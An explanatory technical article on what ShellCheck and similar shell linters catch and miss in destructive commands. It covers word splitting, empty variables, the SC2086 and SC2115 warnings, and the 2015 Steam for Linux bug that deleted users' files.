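# What ShellCheck and other shell linters catch and miss in dangerous commands

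## What does a shell linter look at?

A shell is a program that takes commands as text, from a keyboard or a saved script, and starts other programs to carry them out. Bash, the GNU project's shell, is the usual shell on Linux. Many shell commands delete or overwrite files, mostly without asking first, and a missing pair of quotation marks can make a command delete the wrong files. A linter is a program that reads source code without running it and warns about suspicious patterns. The best-known linter for shell code is ShellCheck, which Vidar Holen began in 2012 and still maintains. *shellcheck*, its page on the Homebrew package manager for macOS and Linux, lists about 309,000 installs in the year to 2 December 2026.

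How much a linter can catch depends on how much of the danger stands in the text of a command. Take this line:

```
rm -rf $dir/*
```

`rm` removes files. Its option `-r` makes it descend into directories, and `-f` makes it skip all confirmation prompts and ignore names that do not exist. `$dir` is the value of the variable `dir`. The asterisk is a glob, a wildcard pattern that the shell replaces with matching file names. The line is presumably meant to empty the directory named in `dir`.

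### From the typed line to the arguments of rm

`rm` never receives this text because the shell processes it first. Under the POSIX standard for Unix-like systems (The Open Group, 2024), a shell breaks its input into words and operators, parses these into commands, and then performs expansions on each word, replacing variables, wildcards and substitutions with text. GNU's *3.5 Shell Expansions*, a page of the Bash manual, gives the order Bash follows. Bash expands variables early, then splits words, then expands wildcards, and removes quotation marks last.

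Word splitting is the least familiar of these. When a variable is not in double quotes, the shell splits its value into separate arguments, by default at spaces, tabs and line feeds. The special variable `IFS` holds the list of splitting characters, and a script can change it. Suppose the current directory contains two directories, `build` with the files `a.o` and `b.o`, and `my build` with the file `c.o`. Three values of `dir` then give three different deletions.

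| Value of `dir` | After variable expansion | After word splitting | What `rm` receives after `-rf` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `build` | `build/*` | `build/*` | `build/a.o`, `build/b.o` |
| `my build` | `my build/*` | `my` and `build/*` | `my`, `build/a.o`, `build/b.o` |
| empty | `/*` | `/*` | `/bin`, `/etc`, `/home` and the other visible entries of the root directory |

With `dir=build`, the line mostly works. GNU's *3.5.8 Filename Expansion* explains that a glob skips names beginning with a dot by default, so a hidden file such as `build/.cache` is not deleted. If nothing matches, Bash passes the literal name `build/*` to `rm`, which ignores it because of `-f`.

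With `dir="my build"`, the line empties the wrong directory. The quotation marks in the assignment keep the two words together, but they are not stored as part of the value. When the shell later expands `$dir` without quotes, it splits the value at the space. `rm` finds nothing named `my`, prints no error because of `-f`, and deletes the contents of `build`, leaving the intended directory untouched. Writing `"$dir"/*` prevents this, since the shell does not split a quoted value. The asterisk has to stay outside the quotes because the shell treats a quoted asterisk as an ordinary character. File names produced by a glob don't need quoting. Matching happens after splitting, and Wooledge, a community wiki on Bash, notes that a matched name with spaces in it stays one word.

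An empty value is worse, and quoting the variable does not help. According to GNU, the shell keeps an empty pair of quotes as an argument when it stands alone but drops it when the rest of the word contains text. So `"$dir"/*` also becomes `/*`, and `rm` starts deleting everything in the root directory that the user has permission to delete. A variable that the script never set behaves like an empty one. The tutorial *Enable safer failure behavior* gives the example of a script that sets `target` and then runs `rm -rf "$targt/cache"`. The misspelled name expands to nothing, so the path becomes `/cache`. `set -u` makes the shell stop at an unset variable, but not at one set to the empty string.

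### Exit status, and why scripts carry on after a failure

Every command returns a number called its exit status when it ends. Zero means success, and any other number means failure. Different numbers can indicate different kinds of failure. GNU's *3.7.5 Exit Status* lists 127 for a command the shell could not find, 126 for one it found but could not execute, and 128 plus the signal's number for one killed by a fatal signal. A script can use the exit status to decide what to run next. In `a && b`, the shell runs `b` only if `a` succeeded, and in `a || b`, only if `a` failed.

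By default, Bash goes on to the next line after a command fails. If a script runs `cd "$dir"` and then `rm -rf *`, a failed `cd` leaves the shell in the directory it was already in, and `rm` runs there instead. A script's exit status is that of its last command, so if the script ends with that `rm` and it succeeds, the script returns a success status to whatever started it, even though `cd` failed.

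GNU's *4.3.1 The Set Builtin* describes `set -e`, an option that makes Bash exit when a command fails. The option has so many exceptions that Wooledge calls the rules "extremely convoluted", adding that they miss some remarkably simple cases and differ between Bash versions. A person or program checking a script therefore cannot treat `set -e` at the top as proof that every later failure will stop it.

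### How ShellCheck turns text into warnings

ShellCheck started as a bot in a chat channel for Bash users, according to Holen's blog post *Lessons learned from writing ShellCheck, GitHub’s now most starred Haskell project* (about 2020). The channel's regulars kept lists of frequent questions and pitfalls, with 178 entries in total by the time of the post, and Holen wanted to see how many of these a program could recognise without human input. In that setting, he could assume that every script was broken, since people would have no other reason to post one, and that the bot would run once per script, on his own machine. Some of ShellCheck's current behaviour comes from those assumptions, including its tendency to comment on code that an experienced author wrote on purpose.

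ShellCheck first parses a script into a syntax tree, a nested structure that records which parts of the code contain which others. For `rm -rf $dir/*`, the tree holds one command with three words, the last of which consists of an unquoted variable, a slash and a glob. ShellCheck then runs a large set of check functions over the tree, each looking for one kind of mistake.

Holen prints one of them in full, a function that checks the dot command, which runs another script inside the current shell. The function does nothing unless the script being checked is for `sh` or `dash`, two simpler shells related to Bash. It issues warning 2240 if a file name and at least one further argument follow the dot, because those shells do not pass the extra argument on. Three one-line tests accompany the function: `. script arg` must trigger the warning in an `sh` script, `. script` must not, and `. script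 arg` must not in a Bash script. The function checks only how the code is written, not whether the file `script` exists or what it would do.

Since version 0.9.0, released in December 2022, ShellCheck also has a data flow engine, which infers from the code what values variables can have at each point. The changelog of ShellCheck (2025) describes the aim as decisions "based on control flow rather than just syntax". If a script sets `dir=build` and doesn't change the variable before using it, this kind of analysis can establish that `$dir` contains no space and that missing quotes are harmless. The warning about unquoted variables was among the first to use the engine, and according to the changelog, other checks were expected to follow gradually. Hackage's *Directory listing for ShellCheck-0.11.0 source tarball* shows that the parser, the tree, the checks and the control flow analysis are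 in separate files. The engine can use a lot of memory and processor time on scripts of several thousand lines. Users can switch it off, but they lose some checks.

ShellCheck labels each finding with an SC code, a number that identifies the kind of warning. ShellCheck introduced these codes in version 0.3.0, in January 2014; earlier versions printed only English messages. Most codes between 1000 and 1999 concern syntax, and those from 3000 up concern features that plain `sh` or `dash` lack. Nearly all warnings about dangerous commands are in the 2000s. The ShellCheck wiki index lists a warning that a command deletes a system directory in that series, along with a remark on a useless `cat`. Every code has a wiki page with an example that triggers it, a correction, the reasoning, and any exceptions.

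If ShellCheck cannot parse a script, it reports the syntax error and skips the remaining checks. Users can hide the error message, but the changelog calls this "purely cosmetic", since the analysis still stops. A report that contains only a syntax error is therefore no evidence that the rest of the script is free of problems.

### Severities, dialects and settings

Each finding has a code and one of four severities, which are, from highest to lowest, error, warning, info and style. The option `-S` sets the lowest severity that ShellCheck reports. The default is style, which includes all four levels, and a project that raises it to "warning" no longer sees info or style findings. Severity does not measure how much damage a command could do. The programmer who writes a check also sets its severity in the code (the dot-command check calls a function named `warn`), so a finding about `$dir` does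 not become more severe when `dir` holds the name of someone's home directory.

What counts as a mistake also depends on the dialect, or variety of shell language. ShellCheck's manual lists five supported dialects: `sh`, `bash`, `dash`, `ksh` and `busybox`. It gives the example `(( area = 3.14*r*r ))`. In an `sh` script, ShellCheck warns that POSIX has no such construct. In a Bash script, it warns that Bash cannot calculate with decimals. In a `ksh` script it gives no warning, because `ksh` can. ShellCheck determines the dialect from a special comment in the file, then from the script's first line, such as `#!/bin/bash`, and then from the file name's extension. The user can also set it with `-s`. If the dialect isn't given in any of these ways, ShellCheck warns that the target shell is unknown. ShellCheck dropped support for Zsh, the default shell on current Macs, in March 2015.

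Users can silence a warning. The comment `# shellcheck disable=SC2035` switches off that code for the command or block that follows, or for the whole file if it stands before the first command, and `disable=all` switches off every warning. The same settings can go in a file named `.shellcheckrc`. ShellCheck looks for this file in the script's directory, then in each directory above it, then in the user's home and configuration directories, and uses the first one it finds. It also adds the contents of the environment variable `SHELLCHECK_OPTS` to its command line. Because the file and the variable are outside the script, the same script can produce warnings on one machine and none on another. The option `--norc` makes ShellCheck ignore the configuration files, but not the comments.

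Some ShellCheck checks are off unless the user enables them with `-o` or an `enable` comment. For example, `quote-safe-variables` recommends quoting variables even when their values are harmless, and `check-unassigned-uppercase` reports uppercase variables that the script uses but never sets. By default, ShellCheck reports such variables only if they are lowercase, presumably because uppercase names often come from the environment.

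Other programs normally rely on ShellCheck's exit status to interpret its result. A status of 0 means that it scanned all files and found no issues, and 1 means that it found some. A status of 2 means that it could not process some file, for example because the file does not exist, while 3 and 4 mean that the user called it incorrectly. ShellCheck returns 1 both for a remark on style and for a warning that a command could delete a system directory. A build system that should stop only for serious issues therefore has to raise the severity threshold with `-S`, select individual warning codes with `-i`, or read the detailed output, which ShellCheck can also write as JSON, a format that programs parse easily.

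The latest release in ShellCheck's changelog is 0.11.0, from 3 August 2025, and Homebrew still listed it as the stable version on 2 December 2026. A sixteen-month gap is normal, as the previous three intervals between main versions ran from about thirteen to seventeen months. Much of 0.11.0 consists of small additions and changes that produce fewer warnings. For instance, the warning about useless `cat` commands is now off by default. The checks most relevant to accidental deletion are much older: those for catastrophic `rm` commands date from March 2014 and the one for an unchecked `cd` from September 2015. Even an old installation therefore has them, although what triggers them has changed since.

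### What the text leaves out

If the script with the `rm` line begins with `dir=$1`, `dir` takes whatever name the user types after the script's own. The script's text is then the same for all three rows of the table, so ShellCheck builds the same tree and produces the same findings whether the run clears out `build` or starts deleting the root directory. Its data flow engine can follow only values that the script itself sets. Values from the user, the environment or the output of another command exist only when the script runs. A warning about such a line means that some value would make it go wrong, though many users will never encounter that value.

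ShellCheck also does not check the disk to see whether `build` exists or what `build/*` would match. Many scripts load their settings from a second file with the `source` command, and by default ShellCheck follows that command only if the user has named the second file as well. The option `-x` removes this restriction. Holen attributes the default to the program's past as a public service that handled strangers' scripts, and concedes that it does nothing useful for a linter on one's own machine. With `-x`, ShellCheck can detect that a settings file assigns an empty string to `dir`, but it still does not check what is in the directory.

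ShellCheck also isn't given the directory in which the command will run. The shell matches a glob like `*` against the current directory, so `rm -rf *` is routine in a scratch folder but disastrous one level up. In an interactive session, earlier commands may also have changed the rules of expansion. If one of them turned on the Bash option `dotglob`, `build/*` also matches hidden files, but the linter still receives the same line.

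## When does ShellCheck warn about an unquoted variable?

Suppose a directory contains three subdirectories named `old`, `logs` and `old logs`, and someone writes this script to delete the third:

```
#!/bin/bash
target="old logs"
rm -r $target
```

The shell splits the unquoted value at the space, so `rm` receives two names, `old` and `logs`. Both exist, so `rm` deletes both, prints no error and returns 0, leaving the directory `old logs` in place. ShellCheck reports SC2086 for the last line, with the message "Double quote to prevent globbing and word splitting." Writing `rm -r "$target"` passes the value as one argument and removes the warning.

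SC2086 is ShellCheck's warning for unquoted ordinary variables. SC2046 covers unquoted command substitutions, where the shell replaces `$(command)` with the command's output, and SC2068 covers unquoted arrays, which are variables that hold a list of values.

### Where SC2086 applies

Besides splitting an unquoted value into words, the shell treats each word as a glob, according to ShellCheck's *SC2086*. This can cause deletions too. With `target='old*'`, the unquoted command removes both `old` and `old logs`, while the quoted one looks for a file literally named `old*`.

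The check does not consider what the command does, so `echo $target` and `rm -r $target` produce the same code at the same severity (info, the second lowest of four levels). Holen sets out where the check applies in the source code of version 0.9.0, and ShellCheck's changelog lists no change to these rules up to 0.11.0. ShellCheck does not warn where the shell would not split the value anyway, for instance inside `[[ $a ]]`, in arithmetic such as `(( $1 + 3 ))`, or in an assignment such as `local foo=$1` in a Bash script. But since version 0.8.0 it has warned about `export var=$value` in a script for `sh`, because some simpler shells do split the value there.

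There is also no warning when the variable supplies the name of the command, as in `$1 --flags`. This exemption leaves a gap in scripts that store a whole command in a variable, perhaps to write it to a log before running it:

```
cmd="rm -r $target"
echo "$cmd"
$cmd
```

Here `$target` is inside double quotes, and `$cmd` on the last line is where a command name would go, so under Holen's rules neither triggers SC2086. The shell still splits `$cmd` when it runs the last line, and `rm` again deletes `old` and `logs`.

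Quotes around a command substitution do not cover the variables inside it. In `rm -r "$(dirname $target)"`, `$target` is unquoted and needs its own quotes.

### What ShellCheck infers about the value

ShellCheck does not issue SC2086 for `$n` after `n=5`, because its data flow engine determines that the value contains no spaces or wildcards. ShellCheck could make some such inferences before it had the engine. It considers a variable clean if every value that can reach the line is an integer, or if the engine has established that the value contains nothing the shell would split or expand. If the engine has no information about the variable, ShellCheck treats it as not clean and warns.

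The tests that accompany the code show how far the inference goes.

| Test script | SC2086? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `a=foo\ bar; rm $a` | yes | The value contains a space. |
| `a=foo\ bar; a=foo; rm $a` | no | The second assignment replaces the first. |
| `rm $1` | yes | The value comes from whoever runs the script. |
| `a=foo$(lol); echo $a` | yes | Part of the value is another command's output. |
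| `a=$((x+1)); echo $a` | no | Arithmetic produces an integer. |
| `x='foo bar'; x && x=1; echo $x` | yes | The second assignment runs only if the command `x` succeeds. |
| `x=1; if f; then x='foo bar'; exit; fi; echo $x` | no | The script ends in the branch that introduces the space. |
| `s='a b'; f() { s=1; }; f; echo $s` | no | The function `f` has replaced the value. |
| `for i in 1 2 *; do echo $i; done` | yes | The glob can match a name with a space in it. |

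In the sixth and seventh rows, ShellCheck has to follow the order in which commands run, so it can't check each command in isolation. It also treats some values as clean because of where they come from. Version 0.6.0 stopped warning about `$#`, the number of arguments, and version 0.9.0 stopped warning about variables that the script declares as integers with `declare -i`.

ShellCheck warns about an unquoted variable when its value is empty. Since version 0.7.1, `a=; echo $a` has triggered SC2086, because the shell drops an unquoted empty variable from the command but keeps a quoted one as an empty argument.

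ShellCheck tends to warn about unquoted variables whose values come from outside the script. It even reports `echo $PWD`, although the shell sets `PWD` to the current directory. Directory names can contain spaces, so this seems the right default for a command that deletes things, but it also produces many warnings about lines that have never failed.

ShellCheck can also wrongly infer that a variable is safe to leave unquoted. The optional check `quote-safe-variables`, which issues SC2248, covers the variables that SC2086 skips because they appear safe. ShellCheck's stated reasons for enabling it are that someone may later change the script so that the variable can hold a space, and that the analysis may have missed an indirect change to the variable. Both are good reasons to quote variables that look harmless in a script that deletes files.

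### Command substitutions and arrays

SC2046 has the severity "warning", one level above SC2086. It applies to `rm $(ls)`, to the older backtick notation, and to a substitution that forms only part of a word, as in `rm foo$(date)`. ShellCheck does not run the inner command or try to predict its output, but it exempts two commands by name: `seq`, which prints a sequence of numbers, and `pgrep`, which prints the IDs of running processes. People who use them this way nearly always want the list split.

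The right fix depends on how many names the inner command prints. If it prints one, ShellCheck's *SC2046* recommends quotes, as in `ls -l "$(getfilename)"`. If it prints several, quotes would join them into one argument, so the page recommends a `while read` loop that handles one line at a time. Adding quotation marks to the output itself does not help. If a program prints `"old logs"`, the shell still splits at the space, and `rm` tries to delete two files named `"old` and `logs"`.

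ShellCheck does not report SC2046 for the unquoted substitution in `for f in $(cmd)`, because the loop needs word splitting to run more than once. Splitting at spaces still breaks file names that contain them, and separate checks cover loops over the output of `ls` and `find`.

SC2068 is an error, the highest severity, and usually concerns an unquoted `$@`, which stands for all the arguments that a script received. Say a cleanup script contains `rm -r $@` and a user runs it with the argument `"old logs"`. Despite the user's quotes, the script splits the name into `old` and `logs` and deletes the wrong directories. `rm -r "$@"` passes each argument separately and intact. Leaving out the quotes also expands wildcards. ShellCheck's page on the warning gives the example of `cp $@ ~/dir` with `/*/*/*/*` among the arguments, which expands into a list of most files on the system. The page allows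 one exception, for code that is supposed to expand wildcards inside individual elements.

The SC2068 check does not use the data flow engine, so ShellCheck reports an unquoted `${a[@]}` even when the array contains only the number 1. It also reports unquoted arrays in `for` loops, where quoting is safe because the loop still runs once per element. ShellCheck reports the similar forms `$*` and `${array[*]}` under a separate code, SC2048, with warning severity. ShellCheck's *SC2048* recommends replacing them with the quoted `@` forms and lists no exceptions.

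ShellCheck rates `echo $@` as an error but `rm -r $target` only as info. With `-S warning`, it reports only the first, so the script with `old logs` passes without a finding. If the script used `rm -r $(cat name.txt)` instead, ShellCheck would report a warning even with this setting. Reading the name into a variable first, with `target=$(cat name.txt)`, lowers the finding to info again, although `rm` receives the same arguments.

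### Code that splits on purpose

Some scripts depend on word splitting. ShellCheck gives the example of a script that collects options for `make`, a program that builds software:

```
options="-j 5 -B"
[[ $debug == "yes" ]] && options="$options -d"
make $options file
```

ShellCheck reports SC2086 for the unquoted `$options` on the last line. If the author adds quotes, `make` receives the whole string as one argument instead of separate options. Quoting can also break an optional argument. When `debug` is empty, `bash $debug script` runs the script normally, but `bash "$debug" script` passes an empty argument first, which Bash takes as the name of the file to run.

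For Bash, the better repair is an array:

```
options=(-j 5 -B)
[[ $debug == "yes" ]] && options=("${options[@]}" -d)
make "${options[@]}" file
```

Each option is now a separate element, and an option that contains a space stays in one piece. Plain `sh` has no arrays, so ShellCheck suggests a function that builds the list in its own arguments. For a single optional argument, `${debug:+"-x"}` expands to `-x` if `debug` has a value and to nothing otherwise. ShellCheck does not warn about this form.

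Contributors to Bitcoin Core, the reference software for Bitcoin, ran into this problem while discussing *test: Enable SC2046 and SC2086 shellcheck rules* (2021). One of their scripts installed two Python packages, `zmq` and `lief`, from a single variable. With quotes around the variable, the installer `pip` rejected `zmq lief` as an invalid requirement. A contributor asked whether some code could not conform to SC2086. Another, hebasto, replied that it seemed so and that the line needed a `disable` comment, but nine minutes later posted a working version that used an array. An earlier proposal for the same project, *lint-shell: Enable SC2046 and SC2086, prevent unintentional word-splitting* (2021), reported 371 lines of output for SC2086 and 17 for SC2046.

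A comment that disables the warning is reasonable where no array is available or the words are fixed. ShellCheck itself uses one for `gcc $(pkg-config --libs openssl) client.c`, because `pkg-config` prints several compiler options that `gcc` must receive as separate arguments. But the comment also hides the problem if the value later includes a file name with a space. Unquoted words are also still subject to wildcard expansion unless `set -f` turns it off.

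SC2086 comes with a machine-readable fix that adds the quotes, and ShellCheck can print its fixes as a patch. The same fix breaks the build when applied to `$options` but prevents a wrong deletion when applied to `$target`. ShellCheck cannot determine from `make $options file` whether the author wanted `$options` split into separate arguments, so somebody has to read the patch before applying it.

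People sometimes keep the string and put quotation marks inside it, as in `args='-lh "My File.txt"'`. The shell treats those marks as ordinary characters when it expands `$args`, and ShellCheck issues two further warnings, SC2089 and SC2090. Running the line through `eval`, which makes the shell interpret a string as code, would make the marks work, but it would also execute any command contained in a file name. ShellCheck's documentation describes how a script that only lists files could run `rm -rf /` this way.

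### What quotes do not protect against

`rm -r "$target"` deletes whatever `target` names. Quoting doesn't help if a user enters `logs` instead of `old logs`, or if a script sets the variable to someone's home directory. It can even allow a mistaken deletion that would have failed without quotes. If someone enters `tax records` by mistake and there is nothing called `tax` or `records`, the unquoted command reports two missing files and deletes nothing, while the quoted one deletes the `tax records` directory.

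For the same reason, ShellCheck gives no quoting warning for a script that contains `target=logs` followed by `rm -r $target`, even if `logs` is the wrong directory. SC2086 only tests whether the value is a single word with no spaces or glob characters. The quoting checks also don't catch an empty variable in a longer path, as in `rm -r "$target"/*`, but ShellCheck has a separate check for that.

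Quotes also do not stop a program from reading an argument as an option. If `target` is `-f`, then `rm -r "$target"` receives a second option and no file name. `rm -r -- "$target"` avoids this because `--` marks the end of the options.

A glob can cause the same confusion, and SC2035 warns about it in commands such as `rm *`. In ShellCheck's example, the directory contains a file named `-f`. `rm` treats the name as an option, leaves the file in place and reports success. A file named `-r` would be worse, because `rm *` would then delete subdirectories, which it normally does not delete. SC2035 has the severity "info" in output reproduced by Openwall (2024). The fix is `rm ./*` or `rm -- *`. *Filenames and Pathnames in Shell* recommends the first, because many programs do not support `--` and people forget to type it. ShellCheck makes an exception for GNU `tar`, which would store the added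 `./` in the names inside the archive.

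## Which rm commands does ShellCheck flag?

In January 2015, users of Steam, Valve's game store and launcher, reported that its Linux version had deleted their personal files. PC Gamer's *Valve investigating scary sounding Steam bug on Linux* describes a user called Keyvin, who moved his Steam folder and then could not start the program. After a crash and a restart, Steam reinstalled itself, and he found that it had deleted every file he owned from the root directory down, including those on a 3 TB external drive. He kept his backups on that drive, according to bit-tech's *Steam for Linux hit by file-deletion bug*. File permissions stop an ordinary user from deleting the operating system's files, but they do not protect the user's own files, including those on mounted drives.

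ShellCheck warning SC2115 flags `rm` commands whose path contains a variable that could be empty, even if the path is quoted correctly. A related warning, SC2114, flags `rm` commands that name a system directory directly.

### How the Steam script reached the root directory

Two lines of the script `steam.sh` were involved:

```
STEAMROOT="$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)"
# ... 342 more lines ...
rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*
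```

The first line is supposed to find the directory that contains the script. `$0` is the name used to start the script, and `${0%/*}` removes the last slash and everything after it, so `/opt/steam/steam.sh` becomes `/opt/steam`. `cd` changes to this directory, `echo $PWD` prints its path, and the shell stores the path in `STEAMROOT`. The `rm` line then deletes the contents of `/opt/steam`.

In *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*, Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues trace what happens when someone runs the script from its own directory without giving a path, for example with `bash steam.sh`. `$0` then contains no slash, so `${0%/*}` is still `steam.sh`. `cd` fails because `steam.sh` is not a directory, so `echo` does not run. The command substitution therefore produces no output, and `STEAMROOT` becomes an empty string. The script continues to the `rm` line, where `"$STEAMROOT/"*`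 expands to every visible entry of the root directory, and `rm` deletes whatever the user has permission to delete.

Users also ran into the bug after moving Steam's directories or running the script with `--reset`, according to CIO's *Scary Steam for Linux bug erases all the personal files*. GamingOnLinux's *steam has a rather silly bug and it can remove your files* (2015) reproduces the script's `rm` line with the comment "Scary!" above it, so at least one programmer seems to have been uneasy about the command.

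ShellCheck would not have helped at the time, because version 0.3.5, the current release in January 2015, gave no relevant warning when Lazarek and colleagues ran it on the script. According to ShellCheck's *CHANGELOG.md* (2025), version 0.3.2 had already introduced SC2114 and SC2115 in March 2014 to detect "some catastrophic" `rm` mistakes, but they evidently did not cover the Steam line. That line is now one of the tests in ShellCheck's source code, so Holen must have extended the checks later, though the changelog does not give a date.

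### The conditions for SC2114 and SC2115

A single function produces both warnings. According to Holen's source code, it checks only `rm` commands with the option `-r`, `-R` or `--recursive`, whether or not `-f` is present. Ubuntu's code comparison of versions 0.10.0 and 0.11.0 shows no change to this function. Both warnings have the severity "warning", so they still appear with `-S warning`, which hides SC2086.

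Both warnings require a recursive option, so ShellCheck misses some destructive commands without one. One of its tests is `rm --recursive /etc/*$config*`, which triggers SC2115 because an empty `config` would make the command delete all visible entries of `/etc`, the directory for system settings. ShellCheck gives neither warning for `rm -f /etc/*$config*`. If an administrator ran that command with an empty `config`, it would leave the subdirectories but delete the ordinary files directly in `/etc`, including the list of user accounts.

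ShellCheck probably also misses dangerous `rm` commands that start with `sudo`. In an older copy of Holen's code, ShellCheck selects its checks for specific commands by the first word, and it recognises `/bin/rm` as `rm`. The first word of `sudo rm -rf /home` is `sudo`, so under that rule the `rm` checks do not run. These commands are especially risky because `sudo` usually runs them as the administrator, so file permissions no longer protect the system's files.

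For a recursive `rm`, ShellCheck compares each argument with a fixed list of paths. The list contains the root directory and 14 others: `/bin`, `/boot`, `/dev`, `/etc`, `/home`, `/lib`, `/lib64`, `/media`, `/mnt`, `/usr`, `/usr/bin`, `/usr/local`, `/usr/share` and `/var`. Each path also matches with `/`, `/*` or `/*/*` at the end. Before comparing, ShellCheck expands braces into separate paths, reduces repeated slashes and asterisks to one, and drops a trailing slash.

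If an argument consists only of literal text and is on the list, ShellCheck reports SC2114, with the message "Warning: deletes a system directory." The example in ShellCheck's documentation comes from Bumblebee, an open-source project for running Nvidia graphics cards on Linux:

```
rm -rf /usr /lib/nvidia-current/xorg/xorg
```

The author meant `/usr/lib/nvidia-current/xorg/xorg`. The stray space gave `rm` two paths, and the first was `/usr`, which contains most of the installed programs. Lazarek and colleagues write that the bug made computers unbootable in 2011. The command contains no variables, so a linter can identify the mistake from the text alone.

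The list omits `/opt`, `/root`, `/sbin`, `/srv` and `/Users`, where macOS keeps home directories. It includes `/home` but not individual home directories such as `/home/alice`. The same typo in `rm -rf ~ /projects/old` would delete the user's home directory, but ShellCheck would not report SC2114 because it compares the literal character `~` with the list.

### How ShellCheck handles variables in a path

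If an argument contains a variable or a command substitution, ShellCheck ignores that part and reports SC2115 if the remaining path is on the list. The table shows the results for several arguments. Holen's tests include the first five, and the results for the last two follow from the rule.

| Argument of `rm -r` | Path without variables | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| `$1/$2` | `/` | SC2115 |
| `/home/$foo` | `/home` | SC2115 |
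| `/etc/*$config*` | `/etc/*` | SC2115 |
| `/{bin,sbin}/$exec` | `/bin` and `/sbin` | SC2115, because of `/bin` |
| `"${DIR}"/{.gitignore,.gitattributes,ci}` | `/.gitignore`, `/.gitattributes` and `/ci` | none |
| `/var/log/$app` | `/var/log` | none |
| `"$prefix"*` | `*` | none |

An empty `app` would make `rm` delete all the system's logs, and an empty `prefix` would make it delete everything visible in the current directory. ShellCheck does not report SC2115 in either case, because neither path is on the list.

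This function does not use the data flow engine. SC2115 therefore also appears when the script clearly gives the variable a value:

```
dir=build
rm -rf "$dir"/*
```

Here `dir` cannot be empty, but ShellCheck drops the variable from the path, checks the remaining `/*`, and warns. It can also miss a dangerous command. If a script sets `dir=/home` and then runs `rm -rf "$dir"`, dropping the variable leaves nothing to check, so ShellCheck gives no warning. It would report SC2114 if `/home` were written directly in the `rm` command.

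### What `${STEAMROOT:?}` does

ShellCheck's *SC2115* recommends this version of the Steam line:

```
rm -rf "${STEAMROOT:?}/"*
```

If `STEAMROOT` has a value, `${STEAMROOT:?}` expands to it. If the variable is empty or unset, the shell prints an error message and does not start `rm`. A script then exits with a failure status, while an interactive shell only abandons the command. A custom error message can follow the question mark, as in `${STEAMROOT:?no Steam directory}`.

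ShellCheck accepts the line because it exempts any argument with `:?`, `:-` or `:=` in one of its variables. `:-` supplies a default when the variable is empty or unset, and `:=` also stores that default in the variable. ShellCheck does not check the default value. Scripts that use `set -u` often contain expressions such as `${dir:-}`, whose empty default keeps an unset variable from stopping the script. `rm -rf "${dir:-}"/*` therefore gets no SC2115 warning, although it becomes `rm -rf /*` when `dir` is empty.

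Without the colon, `${dir?}` stops the command only if the variable is unset, so an empty value gets through. Holen uses this shorter form in a blog post, in an installation command that needs a version number. It is enough there because the likely mistake is forgetting to set the variable. It would not have stopped the Steam bug, because that script set `STEAMROOT` to an empty string. SC2115 therefore does not accept the form without the colon.

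Command substitutions cannot take `:?` directly. For `rm -fr /home/$(whoami)/*`, ShellCheck recommends storing the output in a variable first and then using the guard:

```
user=$(whoami)
rm -fr "/home/${user:?}"/*
```

Even a command as simple as `whoami`, which prints the current user's name, outputs nothing if the system fails to start it. This can happen to any program, for instance when the system has reached its limit on processes.

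One of ShellCheck's own examples shows that the guard is useful even in a script that stops on errors. It belongs to an optional check for hidden failures and appears in Ubuntu's comparison. The faulty version is `rm -r "$(get_chroot_dir)/home"`, and the corrected one is this:

```
set -e; dir="$(get_chroot_dir)"; rm -r "$dir/home"
```

If `get_chroot_dir` fails, `set -e` now ends the script before `rm` runs. The corrected version still triggers a warning under the rule for SC2115, and the warning is justified because `rm` deletes `/home` if `get_chroot_dir` succeeds but prints nothing.

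`${STEAMROOT:?}` checks only that the variable is set and not empty. It cannot detect a wrong path or a directory that also contains other people's data. Steam had the second problem on Windows. GamingOnLinux quotes instructions warning that the uninstaller deletes the entire folder Steam was installed in, so anyone who had installed it directly in `C:\Program Files\` should not run it.

SC2114 has no equivalent of `:?`, because the path is already complete. When deleting a system directory is intentional, for example in a chroot (a directory that a program treats as its root), ShellCheck's documentation suggests adding the comment `# shellcheck disable=SC2114`. Versions up to 0.4.6 also ignored any `rm` command that contained `--`, a convention that the documentation calls arbitrary and that later versions dropped. In those older versions, using `--` to protect against file names that begin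 with a dash could also hide a warning about a system directory.

### A moved slash and an if-test

Lazarek and colleagues used two variations of the Steam script to test whether ShellCheck 0.11.0 recognises the danger or only the form of the command. In one, they moved the slash from the `rm` line to the end of the assignment:

```
STEAMROOT="$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)/"
rm -rf "$STEAMROOT"*
```

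The script still has the bug. If `cd` fails, `STEAMROOT` becomes `/`, and the argument in the second line becomes `/*`, just as before. But ShellCheck no longer warns, because the argument without the variable is `*`, which is not on the list. Adding `:?` would not prevent the deletion, because `STEAMROOT` now contains a slash and is not empty. The guard would work only if the author moved the slash back to the `rm` line.

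The other variation repairs the bug with a test:

```
if [ "$STEAMROOT" != "" ]; then
  rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*
fi
```

`rm` now runs only if `STEAMROOT` has a value, so the failed `cd` does no harm. ShellCheck still reports SC2115, with the same message as for the original script, because it checks the argument of `rm` and ignores the `if` around it. Lazarek and colleagues call the repair obviously safe and write that it can never delete from the root. That is slightly too strong, since a copy of the script stored in the root directory would set `STEAMROOT` to `/` and pass the test. But Steam is very unlikely to be there, and this case is unrelated to the empty value that the warning is about.

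ShellCheck's documentation lists no exceptions to SC2115, so an author with such a test still has to add `:?` or disable the warning. Adding `:?` is better because it takes only two characters and a pair of braces, and it still works if someone later copies the `rm` line to a place without the test.

### Eight commands that can destroy data

SC2114 and SC2115 cover only a small part of what can go wrong with file deletion. The table below applies the rules to eight common forms. "None" means ShellCheck does not warn about possible data loss.

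| Command | Finding | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `rm -rf /home` | SC2114 | The literal path is on the list. |
| `rm -rf ~/` | none | ShellCheck looks up `~`, which is not on the list. |
| `rm -rf "$HOME"` | none | Nothing remains without the variable. |
| `rm -rf "$dir"` | none | Nothing remains without the variable. |
| `rm -rf "$dir/"` | SC2115 | `/` remains without the variable. |
| `find "$dir/" -delete` | none | The check for system paths applies only to `rm`. |
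| `mv draft.txt report.txt` | none | The check for `mv` only looks for a missing destination. |
| `git clean -fdx` | none | There is no check for `git`. |

Holen's tests confirm the result for `rm -rf /home` and for `mv`, though with other file names. The developer Stefan Judis got SC2115 in his editor for a command of the form `rm -rf "$SOME_VAR/"`. The other results come from reading the rules rather than from recorded runs, and those for `find` and `git` rely partly on the older copy of the code.

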